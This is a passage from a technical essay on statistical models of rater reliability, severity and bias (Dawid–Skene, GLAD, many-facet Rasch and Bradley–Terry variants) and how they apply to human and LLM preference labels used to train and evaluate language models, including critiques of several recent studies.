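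More raters help less than the table suggests. With four or more, an analyst can model shared errors, but Albert and Dodd, cited by Pepe and Janes, found that the data usually cannot distinguish one pattern of shared error from another. Assuming different patterns gave very different error rates for the same tests. Pepe and Janes also mention the more basic objection that it is unclear what the estimated accuracy refers to if nobody has defined the disease apart from the tests. The same problem arises for preference labels, because nobody has a reference measurement of which response is better.

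### Hard comparisons

Errors can be correlated even if raters never influence each other and share no bias. Suppose half of the comparisons are easy, and every rater judges those correctly 95 per cent of the time, while the other half are hard, and every rater is right 55 per cent of the time. Each rater is then right 75 per cent of the time overall. If errors were independent, two raters would both be wrong on about 6 per cent of comparisons, but they are both wrong on about 10 per cent because their mistakes fall on the same hard cases. Conditional independence holds within each half but fails when the model pools them. Pepe and Janes describe the same problem in medical testing, where severe cases test positive on every test.

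Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, dealt with this by giving every case its own difficulty. Their model, GLAD, replaces the confusion matrix with a single number $\alpha_j$ for each rater and a positive number $\beta_i$ for each case:

$$P(\text{rater } j \text{ labels case } i \text{ correctly})=\sigma(\alpha_j\beta_i)$$

The difficulty of a case, $1/\beta_i$, here means how hard the case is to judge correctly. The rater's $\alpha$ is the discrimination parameter. A rater with an $\alpha$ of 2 is right 88 per cent of the time when $\beta$ is 1, but only 55 per cent of the time when $\beta$ is 0.1. A rater with an $\alpha$ of zero is guessing, and one with a negative $\alpha$ is usually wrong, so the model counts each of that rater's votes as a vote for the opposite label.

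In a simulation with equal numbers of easy and hard images, GLAD mislabelled 4.5 per cent, the Dawid–Skene model 8.4 per cent and majority voting 11.2 per cent. (The paper gives a ratio of 25 good raters to each bad one, but this must be reversed, since majority voting would almost never be wrong with so many good raters.) GLAD was also more accurate than majority voting on a real task, in which twenty online workers judged whether the people in 160 photographs were smiling with real enjoyment, which shows in a muscle around the eyes. GLAD's labels matched those of two certified experts on 78 per cent of the photographs, compared with 72 per cent for majority voting, a difference of ten photographs.

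Gupta and Narayanan applied similar ideas to pairwise comparisons in *Inferring object rankings based on noisy pairwise comparisons from multiple annotators* (2018). In their model, each rater reverses the true order of two objects with some probability, and in a second version that probability depends on the pair.

GLAD can model hard items but not misleading ones. Because $\beta$ is always positive, a rater with a positive $\alpha$ is never more likely to be wrong than right. If most careful raters were fooled by the invented court case, GLAD would assign the wrong label and rate the item as easy.

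Language models used as raters seem to make correlated errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The models' majority was right 72 per cent of the time, and Kohli estimated that it would have been right about 94 per cent of the time if errors had been independent among questions of similar difficulty. Differences in difficulty explained only 7 per cent of the shortfall, or 13.5 per cent when the questions were divided more finely by difficulty. The Dawid–Skene model and accuracy-weighted voting recovered at most 11 per cent of the shortfall, even with access to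 the correct answers. Some of the models' "errors" may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, since the human majority was sometimes narrow, but that can hardly explain a gap this large.

The pattern is similar for preference labels. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports on ten raters, made from five open-weight models with two prompts each. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so together they carried about as much information as 3.5 independent raters. Six stronger models were more accurate, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.465 on a benchmark of comparisons with known answers. Adjusting for difficulty barely changed the correlation (0.467). The adjustment measured difficulty by the weaker models' mistakes, so it may have missed whatever is hard for strong models. The paper does not claim to have found the cause, but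 shared bias is at least as plausible an explanation as difficulty, and neither the Dawid–Skene model nor GLAD can detect a bias that nearly all raters share.

### The model in preference training

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, used the Dawid–Skene model to clean up training data. They applied their method, reliability-guided preference optimisation (RGPO), to helpfulness judgements in two datasets. MultiPref has 10,461 comparisons, 227 raters and four labels per comparison, and the part of HelpSteer2 that records disagreement has 11,824 comparisons.

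RGPO reduces every judgement to one of three labels: A is better, B is better, or a tie. It uses EM to find the most probable true label for each comparison, then discards the ties. In training, it gives more weight to comparisons where reliable raters agree. For example, if four equally reliable raters split three to one, the comparison gets a consistency score of 0.19 before a further rescaling, compared with 1 for a unanimous vote.

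A rater's reliability is the average of the three diagonal entries in their confusion matrix. Mean reliability was 0.646 in MultiPref and 0.617 in HelpSteer2. The average gives true ties as much weight as either preference, so it can differ from the rater's accuracy. A rater who always spots the better response but never declares a tie would score only 0.667. Reliability therefore depends heavily on how willing a rater is to call a tie. Some raters in MultiPref scored below 0.4, which Huang and colleagues attribute mainly to their having labelled very few comparisons. Pullin and colleagues describe a hierarchical version of the model that can help by pulling such raters' estimates towards the average across raters.

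The Dawid–Skene model has no term for difficulty. Unless it classes a close call as a tie, a rater who happened to get many close calls will look less reliable than one who got easy comparisons. Huang and colleagues therefore give the model too much credit when they maintain that its scores already allow for difficulty because it estimates reliability and true labels together.

RGPO more than doubled the share of ties compared with equally weighted votes, from 12.27 to 29.03 per cent in MultiPref and from 11.71 to 31.90 per cent in HelpSteer2. But it did not label every even split a tie. When two MultiPref raters preferred A and two preferred B on a question about keeping food warm, RGPO labelled A the winner. The estimated matrices must have influenced this result, and the label frequencies may have too. Under equal weighting, A won 60 per cent of the comparisons in MultiPref and B won 28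 per cent, so the model probably assigned A a higher probability than B before counting any votes.

Huang and colleagues then trained two small language models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the cleaned and uncleaned data. They used three methods that train a model directly on pairs of a chosen and a rejected response, without a separate reward model. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO). The table shows the percentage of comparisons that Llama, trained with DPO on MultiPref, won against an older GPT-4 model, with another language model as judge. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are corrected for the judge's preference for longer answers.

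| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.28 | 36.90 |
| DPO, equally weighted votes | 35.55 | 43.70 |
| DPO, without labels that raters were unsure of | 36.08 | 45.20 |
| RGPO without the inferred labels | 35.77 | 42.50 |
| RGPO without the consistency weights | 37.48 | 45.40 |
| Full RGPO | 38.30 | 46.60 |

Most of the gain comes from the inferred labels. The consistency weights did not help on their own, and they added only about a point once the inferred labels were in place. Adjusting the coefficient that rescales the weights had a larger effect, moving the Arena-Hard result between 44.3 and 46.6. RGPO improved 32 of 36 results across both datasets, both language models and all three training methods, and 15 of those improvements were statistically significant. The largest gains came with SimPO, a method that had failed badly on HelpSteer2. Llama's Arena-Hard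 score with SimPO rose from 6.1 to 26.1, still well below the 36.9 it scored without preference training.

RGPO discarded ties, which cut its MultiPref training set by 19 per cent, from 9,177 comparisons to 7,424. (Training time per epoch fell by the same proportion, which Huang and colleagues present as greater efficiency.) The experiment lacks an important baseline, which would drop the same number of comparisons by choosing those with the closest votes, without estimating anything about the raters. This simpler method might have worked just as well. Filtering by the raters' own confidence is not an adequate substitute, because it removed only 4 per cent of the individual labels.

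### Raters who are positions in a list

HelpSteer2 does not record who gave each label. Huang and colleagues therefore treated a label's position in the list as the rater, so "rater 0" is whoever gave the first label listed for each comparison. They acknowledge that these six positions are not people, but argue that the positions capture real differences in how people label. Their evidence is that the positions' reliabilities ranged from 0.479 to 0.699, their scoring patterns differed and training improved.

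If labels appeared in random order, the six positions would have nearly identical confusion matrices, so something systematic must distinguish them, though not necessarily competence. For example, if the later positions contain labels only when the earlier ones disagreed, they will look unreliable because their comparisons are harder. The reliability score would then reflect how the dataset was put together. Training still improved on 16 of 18 results, so better training results cannot show that the model has measured anyone's reliability, in this dataset or in MultiPref.

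They are also poor evidence about the true labels. Huang and colleagues assume that each comparison has a "latent true preference" that reflects a real difference in quality, but they add that it need not be a single objectively correct answer and call it a statistical estimator that combines conflicting labels. An estimator is a calculation, so there must be something for it to estimate. If there is a real difference in quality, a rater's reliability is the chance of recognising it. If the "true" label is only the calculated consensus, reliability is the chance of agreeing with that consensus, and a careful rater with unusual values will score low, just as a careless one does. The equations and the training results are the same under both interpretations.

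The gains bear most directly on the weakest of the four claims that a latent quality exists, which is that the scores summarise how a pool of raters would vote. They support it only indirectly, because the judge in the benchmarks was a language model and not a member of the pool. Huang and colleagues could test the claim directly on MultiPref by fitting the model to three of the four labels on each comparison and predicting the fourth. The gains don't support the claim that one dimension explains the judgements, because the model infers a separate label for each comparison and never gives a response a score. It could infer circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, without violating its equations.

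## How does the many-facet Rasch model separate quality from severity?

Unlike the Dawid–Skene model, the many-facet Rasch model gives each response a quality score. It measures each rater's severity on the same scale and predicts each rating from the response's quality minus the rater's severity.

### From test questions to raters

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published the original model in 1960, for tests with right and wrong answers. Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)*, which is part of the documentation for a program that fits these models, builds the rater version up from it. With θ for a person's ability and δ for a question's difficulty, the original is

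$$\log\frac{P}{1-P}=\theta-\delta$$

where $P$ is the probability of a correct answer. Someone whose ability equals the difficulty has log-odds of 0 and so gets the question right half the time. The formula has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model, except that a person competes against a question instead of one response against another.

Later psychometricians extended the model to scores with more than two levels, and Linacre added the rater in 1989. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish use this version:

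$$\log\frac{P_{nijk}}{P_{nij(k-1)}}=\theta_n-\delta_i-\rho_j-\tau_{jk}$$

The left-hand side is the log-odds that response $n$ gets a score of $k$ rather than $k-1$ from rater $j$ on criterion $i$. The terms on the right are:

- $\theta_n$, the latent quality of the response
- $\delta_i$, the difficulty of the criterion
- $\rho_j$, the severity of the rater
- $\tau_{jk}$, a threshold, which is the extra difficulty of the step from $k-1$ to $k$ for this rater

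Responses, criteria and raters are the "facets" of the model's name. All the terms are in logits, the units of log-odds.

A seven-point scale has six thresholds, one between each pair of adjacent scores. Suppose, for a simpler example, that a three-point scale has thresholds at −1 and 1, and that quality minus difficulty minus severity is 0.5. The log-odds of a 2 over a 1 are then 1.5, and those of a 3 over a 2 are −0.5. The probabilities of scores of 1, 2 and 3 are therefore 12, 55 and 33 per cent, and the average score is 2.21. A rater one logit more severe would give the same response a 1 with 33 per cent probability and a 3 with 12 per cent, for an average of 1.79.

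Thresholds don't have to be evenly spaced, so the step from 6 to 7 can be much harder than the step from 3 to 4. In the simplest version of the model, all raters share the same thresholds. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish give each rater their own, which allows for raters who avoid the ends of the scale. Such a rater's thresholds lie far apart, so only an exceptional response gets a 7. Psychometricians call this habit *centrality* and measure it by the standard deviation of the rater's thresholds.

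### The same gap under every rater

Suppose raters only pass or fail each response, on one criterion, with δ and τ both 0. The log-odds of a pass are then θ − ρ. A response of quality 0.5 goes to a lenient rater of severity −0.8. Its log-odds are 1.3, so it passes with a probability of 0.79. A better response, of quality 1.0, goes to a harsh rater of severity 1.2. Its log-odds are −0.2, so it passes with a probability of only 0.45, and ranking by pass rate would put it below the worse response.

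If the same rater judges both, severity drops out of the difference:

$$(\theta_2-\delta-\rho-\tau)-(\theta_1-\delta-\rho-\tau)=\theta_2-\theta_1$$

The lenient rater would pass the two responses with probabilities of 0.86 and 0.79, and the harsh rater with probabilities of 0.45 and 0.33. The two responses differ by 7 percentage points for the lenient rater and 12 for the harsh rater, but by 0.5 logits for both.

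The same subtraction lets an analyst measure severity without knowing the quality of the responses. If the raters' errors are independent and only one of them passes a response that both judged, the odds that the lenient rater gave the pass are $e^{2}$ to 1, or about 7.4 to 1, because their severities differ by 2. Those odds are the same for good and bad responses. An analyst who counts 88 responses that only the lenient rater passed and 12 that only the severe rater passed can therefore estimate the difference in severity as the natural logarithm of 88/12, which is 1.99.

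The Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), a guide by Thomas Eckes, applies the model to a German language examination in which two raters usually marked each essay. Two of the 18 raters looked equally severe because their average marks were 3.45 and 3.48 on a scale from 2 to 5, but the model estimated their severities at 1.83 and −1.02. The second rater was lenient but had marked weaker essays, as other raters' marks for those essays showed.

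One candidate happened to get the two harshest raters and averaged 4.33, which rounds to level 4. The adjusted average, an estimate of what raters of average severity would have given, was 4.84, which rounds to level 5. The adjustment changed the final level for 53 candidates, about one in six. It corrects for each rater's severity only relative to the rest of the panel.

If every rater scores every response on every criterion, none of this changes the order of the responses, because in Rasch models a higher total score always means a higher estimate of θ.

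### Raters with no responses in common

The model can separate severity from quality only if raters overlap in the responses they score. Suppose two groups of raters score separate sets of responses, and no rater scores responses from both sets. If we add 5 to the severity of every rater in the second group and 5 to the quality of every response they scored, every difference θ − ρ stays the same, and so does the predicted probability of every rating. The model therefore fits the ratings equally well whether the second set of responses is much better or much worse than the first.

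Winsteps' *Subset connectedness* warns that a program will still print estimates in this situation, chosen from infinitely many that fit equally well. The standard errors and fit statistics look normal. HelpSteer3-Preference has this problem because its two vendors' raters never judged the same prompts, and no amount of extra labelling within each vendor would fix it.

A little overlap is enough to link the scales, but not precisely. The Council of Europe guide describes a plan that links four raters, who divide ten candidates between them and all mark one candidate in common. Another plan collects more marks but leaves two separate scales because the first two raters share no candidates with the other two. In the German examination, a single rater linked the panel by re-marking two essays from each of the other 17 raters. Without that rater, the panel would have split into three unconnected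 groups.

The raters must also disagree in both directions on the responses they share, either directly or through other raters. If one rater passes every shared response and the other fails every one, the best estimate of their difference in severity is infinite.

Once data collection has ended, an analyst can link separate groups only by adding an assumption. The analyst can assume that the two sets of responses are equally good on average, which is reasonable if raters received responses at random, or that the two groups of raters are equally severe on average. Winsteps' *Nested facet designs* describes a third approach, in which experts match pieces of work from the two sets that they consider equally good. For HelpSteer3-Preference, the first assumption would be hard to defend because the vendors handled different kinds of prompt. Matching examples would be safer, but it requires new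 judgements from people who can assess both kinds.

### Data that must fit the model

Statisticians usually look for a model that fits their data, but Rasch analysts keep their model even when some ratings don't fit it, because its simple subtraction makes comparisons independent of the rater. They treat the ratings that don't fit as a distorted picture of the latent variable. According to the Winsteps documentation, these ratings can reveal something important, such as a wrong scoring key, but they "do not pertain to the central variable".

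This rule makes sense for an examination board that has already decided what to measure, but it is a poor way to test whether preference ratings reflect a single latent quality, because it assumes they do. If an analyst removes every rater who fits the model badly, the remaining raters will agree on one ordering, even if the original pool was divided between two.

To measure fit, analysts compare each rating $x$ with the rating $e$ that the model expects and divide the difference by the standard deviation that the model predicts:

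$$z=\frac{x-e}{\sqrt{w}}$$

Here $w$ is the predicted variance. A rater's *outfit* is the average of $z^2$ over all their ratings, and it should be close to 1. For example, suppose a rater judges 20 responses, each with a predicted 0.95 probability of passing. Each fail contributes a $z^2$ of 19 and each pass about 0.05. One fail, the expected number, gives an outfit of 1, and two fails give 1.95.

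*Infit* weights each $z^2$ by $w$. This gives less weight to ratings that the model predicts with near certainty, so a few very unexpected ratings affect infit less. Analysts commonly accept infit and outfit between 0.5 and 1.5, and stricter analysts use 0.7 to 1.3. High values mean that a rater is erratic. Low values mean that the ratings are more predictable than they should be, perhaps because two raters consulted each other or because one rater gave the same score on every criterion. A low value can therefore indicate that conditional independence has failed.

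Fit statistics compare ratings only with other ratings, so they cannot reveal a bias that every rater shares.

A different statistic, *separation reliability*, is the share of the variation in a set of estimates that is not measurement error. A high value is desirable for responses because it means the ratings distinguish better responses from worse ones. For raters, a high value means that they differ in severity, so it is almost the opposite of agreement between raters. It was 0.98 for the raters in the German examination, all of whom had been extensively trained.

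These statistics are easy to misread. *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments* (Niu, Bradley and colleagues), a recent paper, analyzed AI safety ratings from DICES, a dataset of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. The analysis covered 100 conversations and five of the dataset's 123 raters, who had answered "no", "unsure" or "yes" to six questions about harm. Severity ranged from −0.83 to 1.66. That gap of 2.49 logits means that the odds of choosing a category over the one below it were 12 times as high for the least severe rater as for the most severe. Because "yes" meant that the chatbot's answer was harmful, the most "severe" rater was the one least willing to call answers harmful.

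The separation reliability of the five raters was 0.99. Niu and colleagues conclude that the raters fall into at least ten distinct levels of severity, which is impossible with five raters. The index they based this on measures how widely the severity estimates are spread relative to their error, and it can exceed the number of raters.

Every rater's infit was very good, between 0.89 and 1.16. But a one-factor model fitted the six questions badly, scoring 0.51 on an index where 0.90 is the usual minimum, and the residuals also suggested several dimensions. Acceptable infit for each rater is therefore weak evidence that the questions measure a single dimension. Niu and colleagues add that the differences in severity may reflect real disagreement about harm.

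### Raters who differ in more than severity

The standard model lets raters differ in severity and, in some versions, in their thresholds, but it assumes that they all have the same discrimination. Uto and Ueno, in *A generalized many-facet Rasch model and its Bayesian estimation*, drop that assumption by multiplying the whole right-hand side by a discrimination $\alpha_j$ for the rater and another, $\alpha_i$, for the task:

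$$\log\frac{P_{nijk}}{P_{nij(k-1)}}=\alpha_i\alpha_j(\theta_n-\delta_i-\rho_j-\tau_{jk})$$

Letting discrimination vary by rater is more realistic, but it gives up the property that Rasch analysts value most. For example, suppose two raters both have a severity of 0, but the first has a discrimination of 2 and the second 0.5. If the other terms are zero, the first rater passes a response of quality 1 with probability 0.88, and the second with probability 0.62. For a response of quality −1, the probabilities are 0.12 and 0.38. The first rater is more lenient on the good response and harsher on the bad one, so neither rater is more severe across all responses. The gap between two responses, in logits, also depends on the rater.

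Uto and Ueno tested their model on 34 university students who wrote four essays each and graded one another's work. Ten more students graded the essays under instructions to grade badly in specific ways, such as being too strict or overusing certain scores. The model's estimates reflected most of these behaviors, except for those of three graders who had to read each essay within 15 seconds. Uto and Ueno expected these graders to have low discrimination, but their estimates were 1.16, 1.34 and 1.18, higher than those of most students who had no time limit.

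The hurried graders may have judged the essays well, or they may have relied on a feature visible at a glance, such as length, that also influenced the other graders. The model cannot distinguish these cases, because it estimates discrimination from how closely a rater's scores follow θ, which is itself estimated from the raters' scores. A developer who used the model to find careless annotators could miss those whose shortcuts match the majority's.

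Uto and Ueno also checked how well ability estimates from different ratings agreed. They repeatedly drew a few ratings per student at random, estimated each student's ability from them, and correlated the estimates across draws. The table shows the average correlations for the students' own grades.

| Method | 5 ratings per student | 10 ratings per student |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.597 | 0.723 |
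| Many-facet model with rater thresholds | 0.617 | 0.764 |
| Full generalised model | 0.651 | 0.774 |

The generalised model did best, but doubling the number of ratings helped more than changing the model. The comparison favours the models somewhat, because they used rater parameters estimated from the complete data, including the ratings each draw left out.

*Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) extends the model further by letting a rater be biased for or against an individual response, letting the previous response influence the next score, and letting discrimination change over a session as raters learn or get tired. These effects are plausible for people who score dozens of AI outputs in a row, but estimating each one requires more from the data. If only one rater scored a response, raising the response's quality by 1 and that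 rater's bias against it by 1 leaves every prediction the same, so only the analyst's prior assumptions can separate the two.

### A new ranking for OpenAI's summaries

The best-known application to AI outputs so far is Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish's reanalysis of OpenAI's summaries. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, had trained language models on human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts and then tested them on news articles. The news data cover 19 systems, including summaries written by people and a baseline that copies the first three sentences of the article. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish used 6,312 ratings by 15 raters on four criteria. (They give 639 as the number of summaries in one place and as the number of articles in another.)

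The raters' agreement was modest, with weighted kappas between 0.31 and 0.50. Most raters had severities near zero, but three tended to be severe and three were consistently lenient. One of the severe raters, Rater 10, also kept to the middle of the scale far more than any other rater.

The systems' ranking changed with the method. The "news-trained model" in the table learned from human-written news summaries, as did T5, an older and larger model.

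| Method | Order of the leading models |
|---|---|
| Average ratings | T5, news-trained model, larger human-feedback model |
| Rasch-type model without rater terms | T5, larger human-feedback model, news-trained model |
| Many-facet model | larger and smaller human-feedback models, then T5 and the news-trained model |

Under the many-facet model, the two human-feedback models also rate higher than the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that average ratings misrepresent the systems, because some systems had lenient raters and others had unusually harsh ones.

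The way OpenAI collected the ratings makes that explanation doubtful. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so a harsh rater lowered every system's average by a similar amount. Correcting for severity should therefore change the ranking very little. Part of the change also appeared in the analysis without rater terms, where the larger human-feedback model had already overtaken the news-trained model.

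The change more likely arose because Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted the model to each system separately, which produced 19 scales. Each scale needs a zero point. They cannot have set the average quality to zero in every fit, because all the systems would then have tied. If they set the average severity to zero, as the Council of Europe guide does, the scales are comparable only if the panel was equally severe towards every system. They don't explain how they linked the scales, and their estimates of the same rater's severity varied from system to system. Either those estimates are noisy or some raters were harsher on some systems than on others. In the second case, the severity estimates may partly reflect a judgement that a system's summaries were worse.

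Noise is very likely. Each system's fit has 90 unknowns, because each of the 15 raters has a severity and six thresholds, five of which are free after the usual constraint. There were only about 330 ratings per system, or about 1,300 scores if each "rating" covers all four criteria. Only 371 summaries had scores from two or more raters, so each system had about 20 summaries to link up to 15 raters. Raters who scored different summaries of the same article are not linked by that article within one system's fit, because each system wrote only one summary per article.

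The large number of 7s adds another problem. A summary that gets 7 on every criterion from every rater has no finite best estimate of θ, so its score depends on how the software handles perfect results. This affects the best systems most. Thresholds can also shift between fits. Suppose the raters give one system only 6s and 7s. That system's fit has only one threshold per rater, which is set to 0 by the usual rule that a rater's thresholds must average zero. In the fit for a weaker system, the same raters use all seven scores, and the threshold between 6 and 7 might be 2.5. A summary equally likely to get a 6 or a 7 would have a θ of 0 in the first fit and 2.5 in the second.

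Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tried to fit one model to all the data, with system as an additional facet, but could not estimate it. They attribute this to identification problems without saying which. A probable cause is that every summary belongs to exactly one system. Adding 1 to a system's term and subtracting 1 from the quality of all its summaries leaves the predicted ratings unchanged, so the data cannot separate the two effects. Winsteps discusses the same ambiguity for students and their gender, and suggests leaving gender out of the model and averaging the students' estimates by gender afterwards. The equivalent here would be to fit a single model to all the summaries, with one severity per rater and no system term, then average the summaries' estimates for each system. The new ranking needs this analysis, which would put all the summaries on one scale.

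OpenAI told raters that "overall quality" could include coherence, accuracy and coverage, so the overall score partly repeats the scores on those three criteria. The model treats it as independent evidence and therefore understates the uncertainty in its estimate of each summary's quality. *Violation of conditional independence in the many-facets Rasch model* (2021) describes a similar case, in which the score on one task depends on the score on an earlier one.

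The overlap also weakens the evidence that the criteria measure one thing. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish found that a single factor fitted the four criteria almost perfectly by some measures, but a criterion that summarises the others would help to produce that result. Dropping it would leave three criteria, and a one-factor model can reproduce almost any correlations among three, so there would be nothing left to test, as with three raters in the Dawid–Skene model. The researchers acknowledge that four criteria are too few for firm conclusions and call the study a proof of concept.

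The original study suggests that length, as well as rater severity, may help explain the human-feedback models' lower average ratings. Their news summaries were about half as long as those of the models trained on news, and Stiennon and colleagues found that the larger human-feedback model nearly matched T5 at similar lengths. Whether a short summary that leaves things out is worse than a long one depends on what the reader wants, so correcting for harsh raters cannot resolve that question. Rater 10's pattern recurs in the fits for many systems, which is fairly strong evidence that this rater used the scale differently. However, the evidence that the human-feedback models wrote the best summaries is weak until someone puts all 19 systems on one scale.

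## What happens to severity when raters compare instead of score?

In the many-facet Rasch model, a rater's comparison of two responses depends only on the difference $(\theta_i-\rho)-(\theta_j-\rho)=\theta_i-\theta_j$. The rater's severity $\rho$ cancels, so the comparison contains no information about it.

The lenient and harsh raters from the pass/fail example have severities of −0.8 and 1.2. Suppose each rater marks two responses, of quality 1.0 and 0.5, independently and, if exactly one passes, prefers that one. The lenient rater passes only the better response 18.4 per cent of the time and only the worse one 11.1 per cent. For the harsh rater, the figures are 30.1 and 18.2 per cent. For both raters, the better response wins 62 per cent of the cases where exactly one passes, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts for a quality gap of 0.5, so their preferences would look alike however many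 comparisons they made.

Anything that depends only on the prompt also cancels. If a question is so hard that every answer to it is one logit worse, the comparisons between those answers don't change. Most reward-model data compare responses to the same prompt, so they can't show whether the winning response was good, just as they can't show a rater's severity. If a reward model gives 2 to both an answer about tax law and a poem, the comparisons it was trained on don't establish that the two are equally good.

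Severity cancels only when the same rater judges both responses. If a developer builds comparisons from separate ratings, the harsh rater may have scored the better response and the lenient rater the worse one. The apparent difference is then (1.0 − 1.2) − (0.5 + 0.8) = −1.5, which makes the worse response look much better.

Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees*, treat the cancellation of severity as a reason to prefer comparisons. They point out that a lenient expert and a strict novice may agree about which of two things is better and still give them very different scores. Their method therefore takes only the order from people and gets the size of the differences from a separate predictive model.

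### The same experts scoring and comparing

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, a study of aesthetic judgements, collected both scores and comparisons from the same people. Five experts for each of three kinds of Chinese painting scored 50 paintings on five criteria, rested for two days, and then compared pairs of the same paintings. Before scoring, they studied reference paintings for the different score levels, which they could look at again at any time. Their average scores still differed widely, and the share of 1s and 5s ranged from 10 to 81 per cent.

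Neither habit has an equivalent in the comparisons, where the experts differed in how often they chose the painting labelled A (52.8 to 70.0 per cent) and how often they declared a tie (0 to 25.7 per cent). Every expert chose A more than half the time, which suggests a position bias unless the better painting was usually labelled A.

The experts' rankings agreed better when they came from comparisons. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all raters produce the same ranking, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for scores. It would be natural to credit the disappearance of severity, but that cannot be the main reason. Subtracting a point from all of an expert's scores does not change that expert's ranking, so severity had mostly dropped out of both figures already. (It can still matter at the ends of the scale, where a severe expert may give two unequal paintings a 1.)

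A likelier reason is that five possible scores for 50 paintings produce many ties, especially from an expert who mostly uses 1 and 5. Each expert also made about 24 comparisons per painting on each criterion but gave only one score, and the comparisons took about 108 of the 115 hours. In a fairer test, the researchers turned each expert's scores into implied comparisons on the same pairs. Agreement beyond chance was 0.306 for the implied comparisons and 0.373 for the real ones, so comparing does seem to help experts make finer distinctions.

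Comparisons alone leave the units of quality arbitrary. The researchers used two methods to convert the comparisons into scores on the 1–5 scale. The two sets of scores ordered the paintings almost identically but differed by 0.28 points on average. When the researchers then fixed the scale with a few "anchor" paintings whose ratings the experts had largely agreed on, the difference fell to 0.16 points. The anchors restore an absolute standard, but that standard comes from the panel itself, so if all five experts were severe, the anchors' ratings would be too low.

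### What a comparison still records

A rater's discrimination still affects comparisons, because it multiplies the difference between two responses instead of shifting both. Any bias that favours one response in the pair over the other also still affects them.

Position bias is the easiest to measure. Suppose raters choose response A over response B 80 per cent of the time when A is on the left and 60 per cent when A is on the right. The log-odds are 1.39 and 0.41. Their average, 0.90, is the difference in quality, and half the gap between them, 0.49, is the advantage of being on the left. This works even if every rater has the same bias, because an experimenter can swap the positions without changing the texts.

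A bias towards a kind of response is harder to separate. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, describe a model called BARP, which gives each rater $s$ a bias $b_s$ towards members of a group:

$$P(s \text{ prefers } i \text{ to } j)=\sigma\big(r_i-r_j+b_s(g_i-g_j)\big)$$

Let $g$ be 1 for long responses and 0 for short ones. When both responses are long, the bias cancels just as severity does. When only one is long, the bias affects the vote, so we can tell from the data that one rater favours length more than another. We can't tell how much the raters favour it on average, because adding 1 to every rater's $b_s$ and subtracting 1 from the $r$ of every long response leaves all the predictions the same. If all raters favour long responses equally, the votes fit a shared bias just as well as they fit long responses being better.

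GLAD has a separate difficulty parameter for each case, but a Bradley–Terry model calculates the difficulty of a comparison from the gap between $r_i$ and $r_j$, which is estimated from the comparisons. Under this model, a pair far apart on the scale should be easy for every rater with some discrimination.

### Models of an unreliable rater

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, proposed Crowd-BT, which mixes right and reversed choices. Rater $s$ follows the Bradley–Terry model with probability $\eta_s$ and otherwise follows it backwards:

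$$P(s \text{ prefers } i \text{ to } j)=\eta_s\,\sigma(r_i-r_j)+(1-\eta_s)\,\sigma(r_j-r_i)$$

At $\eta_s=1$ this is the ordinary model. At 0.5 the formula gives 0.5 for every pair, so the rater's votes have no effect on the scores. At 0 the rater always follows the reversed model, so the fit treats each vote as if a perfect rater had voted the other way.

Another approach multiplies the gap by the rater's discrimination, written $\beta_s$ here:

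$$P(s \text{ prefers } i \text{ to } j)=\sigma\big(\beta_s(r_i-r_j)\big)$$

A $\beta_s$ of 0 means that the rater chooses at random, and a negative value means that the rater tends to choose the lower-scoring response. The two models make very different predictions for obvious pairs. The table shows the chance that a rater picks the better response.

| Gap in $r$ | Crowd-BT, η = 0.8 | Multiplied gap, β = 0.5 |
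|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 64% | 62% |
| 4 | 79% | 88% |
| 8 | 80% | 98% |

The Crowd-BT rater gets one in five comparisons wrong however obvious they are, like someone who sometimes clicks without reading. The other rater often misjudges close pairs but rarely misses a large difference. The two are nearly indistinguishable on close pairs, so a dataset made up of them, such as two strong models' answers to each prompt, will give little evidence about which description is right.

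*Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer, 2026) uses a third version, BBQ, in which a rater makes an informed choice with probability $q$ and otherwise tosses a coin. This is the same as the attention model in *How Humans Help LLMs*. It is also the same as Crowd-BT with $\eta=(1+q)/2$, except that $q$ cannot be negative, so BBQ cannot represent adversarial raters. It treats a rater who disagrees with nearly everyone as a coin-tosser and ignores their choices.

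None of these models asks what an inattentive rater responds to. FactorBT, from Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, does:

$$P(s \text{ prefers } i \text{ to } j)=\lambda_s\,\sigma(r_i-r_j)+(1-\lambda_s)\,\sigma(b_s\cdot x)$$

The rater judges quality with probability $\lambda_s$ and otherwise reacts to irrelevant features of the task, coded in $x$. One feature might be 1 when response $i$ is on the left and −1 when it is on the right. The weights $b_s$ describe how strongly the rater reacts to each feature. Unlike Crowd-BT, FactorBT can model a rater who always picks the left-hand response as biased rather than random.

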